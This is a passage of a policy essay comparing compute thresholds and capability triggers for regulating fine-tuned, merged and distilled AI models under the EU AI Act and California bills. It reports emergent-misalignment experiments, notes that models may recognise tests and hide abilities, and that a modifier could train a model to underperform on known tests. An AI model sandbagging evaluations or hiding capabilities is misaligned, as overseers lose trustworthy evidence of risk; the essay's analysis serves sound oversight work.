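Pacchiardi and colleagues set no numerical threshold for the profiles, CAPA or the proxies, because they consider that a matter of policy and law. They know of no technique that would let a provider calculate in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change its model and prepare for that range before release, and they doubt that one will arrive soon. With deep learning, nobody can generally predict the effect of new data before seeing it.

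A more recent experiment suggests that partial predictions may be possible. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict a model's scores on individual test questions after a particular narrow fine-tune from its internal activity on those questions before the fine-tune. This is still far from a limit that holds for any fine-tuning data a stranger might use.

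### When a tiny fine-tune changes behaviour broadly

A few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task they teach. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and it then gave hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code in 43 steps, and another copy on secure code for comparison. They then had the models complete 240 sentences on unrelated subjects.

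If examples average 1,000 tokens, the fine-tuning data comes to 5.4 million tokens, about one two-millionth of the data for a base model trained on 10 trillion. Yet GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose by 13.4 percentage points. Among the open models, the effect appeared in both runs only for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two largest families in the test. It appeared in one run for three others and in neither run for the rest. The size of the fine-tune can't explain these differences, because it was the same for every model.

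Fine-tuning the same model with the same data and compute can also produce quite different models. When Schreiber and Goldstein lowered GPT-4o's learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, to 3 per cent of its previous value, about three-quarters of the misalignment disappeared. The model kept almost all of its performance on the coding task. Lowering the learning rate doesn't change the number of operations.

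The content of the data also doesn't easily predict how much a model's behaviour will change. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares several harmful datasets on a 32-billion-parameter model. Bad medical advice changed the model's behaviour more broadly than insecure code did, but the most openly harmful dataset, on extreme sports, had much less effect than the medical one.

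Chance alone can change how a fine-tuned model behaves. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) repeated each of 36 fine-tuning setups 59 times, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the examples. In one setup, which used 2,000 examples, most runs produced an accurate detector of false answers, but about one in five failed, and several of those did little better than guessing. The model was a small classifier, so general-purpose models may vary less. Still, an experiment that follows Pacchiardi and colleagues' protocol should repeat each run, and a regulator that wants to know how a particular model behaves has to test that model.

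### When a large one changes little

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) used 12 public benchmarks to compare almost 30 models before and after further training. It counted the questions that each model answered correctly only before the training and those it answered correctly only afterward, then subtracted the changes expected from guessing.

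Two of the models are useful to compare because they share a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Its pre-training used 18 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024). Hui, Yang and colleagues trained a coding version on another 5.5 trillion (*Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, 2024). The mathematics version had a dataset of over 1 trillion, according to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025). Because the parameter count stayed the same, these token counts also give the approximate share of compute, assuming the developers went through the mathematics data once.

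| Model | Further training | Questions lost | Questions gained | Accuracy before and after, adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | About 31% of the base model's compute | 7.6% | 6.2% | 60.4% to 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | About 6% | 12.9% | 6.3% | 60.4% to 50.1% |
| INTELLECT-2 32B | Large-scale reinforcement learning | 1.3% | 1.4% | 79.0% to 79.2% |
| OpenMath2 8B | Large-scale supervised fine-tuning | 28.8% | 4.2% | 54.5% to 21.1% |

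The coding version had about five times as much further training as the mathematics version, but lost fewer of its earlier abilities. Part of the difference may come from the test, in which the mathematics model could write only about 4,000 tokens per answer and the coding model about 32,000. The mix of data probably matters more. Hui and colleagues kept 20 per cent general text and 10 per cent mathematics in the coding model's data. In their trials, a model trained on code alone scored 42.8 on a general-knowledge test, compared with 62.9 for one trained on the mixture they chose.

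The coding model's average fell by less than 3 points, but its individual answers changed much more. The average also doesn't measure programming ability, which improved considerably. Whether the 31 per cent modification made a "new" model therefore depends on whether the regulator looks at general abilities, individual answers or programming.

INTELLECT-2 is a clearer example of extensive training that had little effect. Its scores on the general benchmarks hardly changed, and according to Harmon and colleagues it gained almost nothing even on the mathematics tests it was meant to improve on. OpenMath2 also had large-scale training but lost more than half of its measured accuracy. Harmon and colleagues found that no single factor, including the amount of data, explained the results for heavily trained models. Training on small reasoning datasets usually changed the models little, so the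 insecure-code result is not typical of small fine-tunes.

Merging models can change behaviour a lot while using very little compute. When Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights of the reasoning model OpenThinker3 with those of the model it came from, the merged model often repeated words without reaching an answer.

These results also depend on the format of the questions. When Harmon and colleagues gave the coding models questions in a chat format, the models often added code that obscured their answers, and so appeared to have forgotten much more. A regulator would have to fix the format of its tests in advance, or companies could choose the format that shows the least change.

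### Looking for a better proxy than compute

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied what predicts how much a model forgets. They fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings. The best predictor was the KL divergence on questions from the new task, which measures how far the modified model's output probabilities have moved from the base model's. It explained about 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and 96 per cent in a much simpler image model. The size of the change in the weights did not reliably predict forgetting.

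Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could reach the same performance on the new task, but reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities. Reinforcement learning also usually takes more compute, so the less disruptive modification can count as the larger one under a compute-based rule.

The KL divergence is relatively easy to measure if a company has both models' weights, and it requires no tests of old abilities. But in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), its correlation with forgetting across several models and datasets was only 0.52, so a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. If the relationship were linear, the divergence would explain about 27 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Even a perfect predictor of forgetting would not show whether the model had gained a dangerous ability, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

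Other researchers measure changes inside the model. *TuCo* (2025) describes how to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to each response, which could help find the questions on which a modified model has changed most. But a model can change internally with little change in its behaviour. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), three models reorganised internally during fine-tuning while the share of harmful requests they refused stayed at about 2 to 3 per cent. In a fourth model, the share rose to between 8 and 40 per cent, depending on the training objective.

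### What this means for 15 per cent or a third

If an outside company had made the two Qwen models, the coding version would have fallen just short of the EU's one-third threshold and well above Pistillo and Villalobos's 15 per cent. The mathematics version would have been below both thresholds, although it lost more of its general abilities. The insecure-code fine-tune was hundreds of thousands of times too small to meet either one. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover almost every hobbyist's fine-tune, and most of those probably change the model very little.

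The evidence doesn't show behaviour changing steadily with compute, so choosing a better percentage won't solve this. Compute would pass the last step of Pacchiardi and colleagues' protocol only if it predicted behavioural change well enough for a given method, and none of these experiments shows that it does. Even if it did for one method, another would probably need a different limit.

However, these experiments mostly measured lost abilities and changed tendencies. Compute may be a better guide to gained abilities, because those are harder to produce. Teaching a model a large new field may well take a lot of training. But the training that gave R1-Zero its large gains in mathematics used too little compute to reach a one-third limit.

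Regulators can still use a fixed fraction to decide who must document new training data, because that duty depends on the amount of training rather than its effect. The fraction is a much weaker basis for assuming that a smaller modification left the model's risks unchanged. For base models with systemic risk, the Commission could keep the one-third threshold as an automatic trigger and ask companies below it to run a short, fixed set of tests before release. The tests would have to cover tendencies as well as abilities, because the insecure-code fine-tune might have barely changed the model's scores on capability tests.

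## Capability triggers applied to the same cases

A capability trigger imposes duties based on what a model can do. It avoids most questions about whose training compute to add together, because two identical models get the same result whatever their training histories. But someone has to test every model that might qualify, and the outcome depends on how well they test.

### Frontier models below 10^26

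Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which strengthens the case for capability triggers. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better training methods. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the pace of its research.

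Under SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of a larger model, but it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for smaller ones. A start-up that used the same methods and never trained anything larger would have no duties under the law.

The EU's threshold would still catch a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP. But according to a statement quoted by backslashN, many of the Claude models used "considerably less" than 10^26, so some may have stayed below 10^25. Anthropic has called since June 2026 for lowering the American threshold for large developers to 10^25. That would help until better methods made the lower threshold too high as well. Someone replying to backslashN's post guesses that methods introduced during 2026 cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third. If so, a model that took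 3 × 10^26 FLOP early in the year would have taken 10^26 by the end.

Pachocki's alternative measure, pre-training loss or perplexity, leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan also objects that a developer can very easily make it look worse, and that capping it would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think developers could manipulate it, but would accept it as part of a wider scheme.

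### The EU's moving standard

The AI Act's presumption at 10^25 FLOP is a proxy for a capability trigger. A model belongs in the top class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

The European Commission reads this as a moving standard, so the required level rises as the best models improve. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue for a nearly fixed one. They point out that under a moving standard, GPT-4 could have left the top class when GPT-4o appeared, although it was no safer than before. Developers also tend to maintain older models less carefully. Hacker and Holweg would use the best models of August 2024, when the Act entered into force, as the reference point and raise the level only gradually.

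The choice between a fixed and a moving standard affects modified models because people keep building on old ones. Suppose a company takes a two-year-old model with systemic risk and trains it further, using 40 per cent of its original compute. The Commission presumes that the result also has high-impact capabilities, but the company can argue that newer models have surpassed it. That argument would fail under a fixed standard. A moving standard keeps the top class small, which suits a regulator with limited staff. But it is a poor guide to danger, because a model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't lose that ability when a better model comes out.

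A provider that wants to rebut the presumption must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It doesn't accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for rebuttal. This is especially sensible for open-weight models, since a modifier can remove the safeguards.

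The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on the basis of criteria such as its size, benchmark results and number of users. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. For the outsider who adds 31 per cent to a base model's training compute, designation could come months after the release, and only if the Commission learns about the model and accepts that the outsider is its provider.

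Strictly speaking, a model with high-impact capabilities is in the top class from the moment it has them, even if it took less than 10^25 FLOP and the Commission has made no decision. But the guidelines require notification only when a model crosses the compute threshold or when someone modifies a top-class model heavily enough to become its provider. They also leave the choice of capability tests to later legislation. A provider could therefore be subject to the full duties without having to notify the Commission, and without an official test to determine whether those duties apply.

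### SB 1047's performance clause

The early text of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any model that its developer could expect to perform about as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. thezvi notes that this fixed capability standard would have made the bill stronger over time, since better methods let developers reach the same level with less compute. The frontier Claude models of 2026 that were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would almost certainly have been covered.

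The standard would have been awkward to apply because outsiders knew of no model that large in 2024. A developer would have had to estimate what such a model could do and compare its own model with the estimate. The draft's exemption for derivatives would also have let a company reach the 2024 capability level by fine-tuning someone else's smaller model.

In June 2024 the legislature removed the clause and required a model to exceed both 10^26 FLOP and a training cost of $100 million. thezvi, who opposed the change, blames industry lobbying and false claims about the bill. The cost floor directly addressed critics' concern that the bill would burden academics and small businesses. thezvi replies that the earlier draft already protected these developers, because they could claim an exemption by showing that their model was behind others that had no hazardous abilities. That is true, but claiming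 the exemption would have required a technical argument about the model, whereas under the new text a developer only had to add up its computing costs.

### When companies test a model again

Most experience with capability triggers comes from companies' own safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer names in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. The developer then tests its models for these abilities and uses the results in decisions about development and release.

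A framework also needs a rule for retesting a model after further training. The early ones set intervals in "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better methods:

| Framework | Effective compute | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Twofold increase | None |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold increase | Three months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold increase | Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements |

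These intervals are much wider than the EU's one third. If methods stay the same, a developer that adds 31 per cent to its model's compute reaches 1.31 times the original amount, which is below all three, so only the time limits would lead to a new test.

Later versions rely more on judgement. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covered every new frontier model it planned to release, but it covered smaller updates and distilled models only if their abilities had risen unexpectedly. This is somewhat circular, since a company may need to test a model to discover an unexpected rise. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

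Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, now relies on periodic risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these set out the level of risk and the company's reasons for going ahead. An outside party reviews any report that concerns a "highly capable" model and that Anthropic has significantly redacted. A report can cover several versions of a model as well as unreleased ones, so Anthropic doesn't have to decide whether each round of training made a new model.

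In July 2025 OpenAI released an agent from the same family as its o3 model that could also use a web browser, a terminal and outside data sources. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* puts the launch in the "High" category for biology and chemistry, which activated extra safeguards. A capability trigger can reflect whatever the tools contributed to that decision, which a count of training operations leaves out. Although GPT-6.2 followed GPT-6 within months, the contents of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) show that OpenAI repeated its assessments in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement for the new model.

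But these frameworks bind only the companies that wrote them. If an unrelated company modifies an open-weight model, the base developer's policy doesn't require anyone to test the result.

### A compute line plus a risk scan

Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test for outside modifiers, called compute and consequence scanning. A modifier would become a provider if it used more than a third of the base model's training compute, or if a structured scan found a major new or increased risk. Either would be enough, unless the modifier produced extensive evidence to the contrary.

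The scan comes from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by severity, likely frequency and ease of detection. For a language model, the team would look at the new data, the intended use and the people who might be harmed. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would usually raise no major risk, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files would.

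Hacker and Holweg take the one-third figure from the AI Office's April 2025 draft, but read it as a share of the base model's compute, as in the final guidelines. They concede that a third may seem too high, since very few modifications would reach it, but accept it because the scan covers all modifications below that threshold and companies get a clear rule for the largest ones.

One simpler rule would treat every fine-tune as significant until tests prove otherwise. This would fit the AI Act's focus on risk but overburden companies that lack the staff to run the tests. It would be easier to assume that small fine-tunes are harmless by default, but experiments on emergent misalignment, such as the one that fine-tuned a model on insecure code, show that this assumption is technically wrong.

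A change in systemic risk would bring the full duties of the top class, while any other significant risk would bring only the ordinary duties. This is a weakness because the ordinary duties don't address most of the risks a scan would find. One of the paper's examples is a model that falsely accuses a real person of a crime after being fine-tuned on news reports. Its modifier would have to document the change and the new data, but wouldn't have to stop the false accusations.

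The line between major and minor risks is also uncertain. Hacker and Holweg would treat the false accusations as grounds for making the modifier a provider. But they would apply ordinary negligence law when an industrial assistant endangers workers by citing outdated manuals, because the fault lies in the document database and not in the model. The distinction is legally defensible, but it means a scan can find a risk of death without triggering the rule.

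The scan's best feature is that a company can examine its data and purpose before training, so a plan to fine-tune a model on hazardous chemistry would trigger the rule in advance. The scan is less useful for catching unexpected changes in behaviour, because the content of the data doesn't reliably predict how broadly a model's behaviour will change. Someone has to test the finished model to find those changes.

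### Six cases under both triggers

The earlier cases are easier to compare under one capability rule. Suppose that anyone releasing a new or modified model must first run a fixed set of tests, and takes on the full duties if the model reaches a specified level in any of them.

| Case | Who must act, and when, under compute rules | Who must test, and when, under the capability rule | What compute misses | What testing misses |
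|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to its model of 8 × 10^24 | EU: the developer, once it foresees crossing 10^25 | The developer, before releasing the new version | Dangerous gains below 10^25 | Harm from internal use before the tests |
| An outsider makes the same addition, 31% of the base | EU: probably nobody | The outsider, before release | A total above 10^25 | A release that the regulator never hears about |
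| A coding company and then a medical company modify a base of 6 × 10^24 | EU: possibly nobody | Each company, before its own release | A total of 1.04 × 10^25 | Gradual change, if each company tests only the difference it made |
| A student of 3.4 × 10^24 learns from a teacher of 5 × 10^25 | EU: the student's provider, with ordinary duties from release | The student's developer, before release | Abilities that came from the teacher | Narrow abilities outside the tests |
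| A developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 and its affiliate adds 2 × 10^25 | SB 53, narrow reading: nobody | Whichever company releases the model | A total of 1.1 × 10^26 | Use within the group before release |
| A small fine-tune adds a dangerous skill | EU: nobody. SB 1047: the base developer, before releasing a covered base model | The modifier, before release | The skill itself | The skill, if the tests don't cover it or the modifier skips them |

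The capability rule does best where training passes between companies or models. Splitting a run doesn't make the finished model less capable, so the affiliates gain nothing by splitting it. The outsider at 31 per cent gets the same treatment as a single developer with an identical model. In the chain, a fixed capability level works better than a test of how much each company changed the model, because small steps eventually reach that level however many companies take them.

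Under a capability trigger, a regulator can classify the distilled student without estimating the teacher's compute, which the student's developer may not know. If there are no test results, the regulator could presume, as Hacker and Holweg suggest, that a model distilled from one above a threshold has the same generality and capabilities as its teacher unless there is evidence to the contrary. That presumption seems too strong for a weak student trained on a few thousand answers, but reasonable for a large one that a company advertises as nearly equal to its teacher.

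The small fine-tune is the hardest case for both rules. Only the capability rule can catch it by regulating the modifier, and only if every modifier has to run the tests. At $1,000 per model, testing the 80,000 modified versions of Llama that Pistillo and Villalobos mention would have cost $80 million, mostly for models that posed no new danger. Exempting modifications below some amount of compute would save most of that money, but it would also exempt small fine-tunes that are dangerous.

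For small modifications, it therefore makes more sense to test the base model once, before release, by having experts fine-tune it for dangerous purposes on a small budget. These tests find the dangerous skills that a small fine-tune can bring out, and one company pays for them instead of thousands. They can't cover a modifier who has unusual data, such as unpublished laboratory results. In that case, scanning the data would work better.

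### What a good test costs

A price of $1,000 is realistic only for automated questions, which measure a model's knowledge better than they measure whether it would help a real person do harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more direct way to test for biological weapons risk. Novices simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates.

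Such trials need many people. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the model, a standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 reflects the usual choices of a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. If the model raises the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, each group needs about 196 people. Comparing a modified model with its base can take far more, because the difference is often smaller. Detecting a rise from 20 to 25 per cent, for example, takes about 1,090 people in each group. A large laboratory can afford a trial with 400 participants for its main model, but a small company can't run one with more than 2,000 for every fine-tune.

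Hacker and Holweg propose simpler compliance options for small companies, which would still be liable for any harm they caused. They also want the base provider to test its model in general settings and the modifier to test only its own version in its intended setting. That would reduce the cost, but measuring a small effect would still require just as many people, so a modifier would have to settle for cheaper, less certain tests.

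### Scores near the cut-off

A compute count can be wrong by 30 per cent, but a test score also varies by chance. Suppose duties begin when a model answers at least 60 per cent of 200 questions correctly. A model that would get 63 per cent right over an unlimited number of such questions still has about a 17 per cent chance of scoring below 60. If its developer can try five fresh sets of questions and report the lowest score, the chance of avoiding the duties rises to about 61 per cent:

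1 − (1 − 0.17)^5 ≈ 0.61

A regulator can limit this by fixing the number of attempts and requiring developers to report all of them. It can also choose the questions itself, as long as it keeps them secret from developers.

How testers configure a model also affects its score. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. In figures reported by 机器之心, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. Anthropic ran the Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. If the cut-off were 177, that difference in configuration alone could have determined which company had to comply.

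The same figures raise a problem for the EU's moving standard. Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, while an unreleased one reached 186.3 in November. If the "most advanced models" include unreleased ones, a competitor whose model matched Fable 5.2 could argue that the model was well behind the frontier. The competitor would need its rivals' confidential results to prove this, so a standard based on released models would be more workable.

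Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal units, so one more point doesn't always mean the same improvement. This is a serious problem for a rule about how much a modification changed a model, such as the Commission's standard of a significant change in capabilities, because a five-point gain may be trivial at one end of the scale and large at the other. A cut-off is still possible, since it only requires a scale that puts models in the right order.

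### Tests that find too little

A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better instructions, added tools or a little fine-tuning may make it much more capable. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 accounted for this by treating a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. That is the right standard for danger, but the result then depends on the experts' skill and effort.

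Developers also have little reason to try hard when testing their models for dangerous capabilities. In his case against perplexity, Kaplan argues that a company can't easily make its model look weak on a general capability index, because it would have to sell a worse product or lie. That holds for programming and mathematics, which customers pay for, but not for helping to make a weapon, where a low score doesn't hurt sales because no legitimate customer wants the capability. Independent testers are the obvious remedy. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving some of them access similar to an employee's, but small modifiers have no such arrangement.

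A model's own behaviour can distort test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that the company's models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often than it has detected. A modifier could even train a model to do badly on known tests but keep the ability for other uses.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores no longer show which is more capable, and a rule that covers any model matching the best would cover every model with a near-perfect score. Replacing the benchmark can then change a model's legal status even though the model hasn't changed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a review by the evaluation group METR, concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research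 are also becoming harder to measure. Compute thresholds become outdated too, but regulators can at least keep measuring the same quantity.

### No warning before training

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but can test its capabilities only once some version of it exists. By then, employees may be using the weights and thieves may be able to steal them.

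Forecasts can narrow this gap. The European Commission accepts predicted benchmark results from providers that contest their classification, and Kaplan describes pre-training loss as useful for predicting how strong a model will be. But Anthropic warns in its risk report that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. Forecasting is harder still for an outside modifier, who may have only one base model, one dataset and no earlier results to extrapolate from.

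OpenAI announced that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. A model at the Critical level, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A law could similarly impose light duties once a developer suspects that a model will reach the level, and full duties once tests confirm it.

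Anthropic went further and applied one of its thresholds to models it hadn't yet built. The threshold concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers found the wording unclear. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

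Both statements can be true, because one is about a company's research and the other is about a single model. For abilities like this one, a trigger that applies to the whole company may suit the risk better. It would also remove any reason to split training among several models, but it would not address an outsider who modifies one of those models.

Another option is to delay use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies keep a new frontier model out of their own AI research for a number of days after training while they evaluate it. This would partly close the gap for internal use that appears twice in the table. For an open-weight model, the equivalent is to delay release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

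### Who answers for an inherited ability

If a modified model fails a test, the regulator still has to decide whether the base developer or the modifier is responsible. The EU's one-third threshold settles this only for large modifications.

For civil liability, Hacker and Holweg would compare the modified model with its base model. If the base model doesn't produce the harmful output often enough to be statistically significant, the modification must be the cause and the modifier is liable. If it does, the base provider is liable. If both contributed, an injured person could claim the full amount from either. The comparison requires someone to keep a copy of the base model.

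The method works well for new faults, such as false accusations that come from the fine-tuning data. It works less well for abilities that a base model has but normally refuses to use. Suppose a base model gives useful answers to 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and its fine-tuned version to 600 in 1,000. The comparison would make the modifier responsible. But if the testers first removed the refusals from both versions, both might answer 600, which would show that the knowledge came from the base model. The result therefore depends on whether the regulator chooses to test the models with their refusals in place or removed.

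The base developer gave the model its knowledge and, if it published the weights, made it possible for anyone to remove the refusals. The modifier removed them. A rule could reflect this by making the base developer responsible for any ability that experts can bring out before release with a small amount of fine-tuning, and the modifier responsible for deliberately removing safeguards and for any ability that its own training added. The two companies could still disagree about what counts as a small amount, so a regulator could set a limit on the compute for the experts' fine-tuning, for example 1 per cent of the base model's training compute. This limit would also be a compute threshold, but it would determine how thoroughly a developer has to test its model rather than whether it has to test it.
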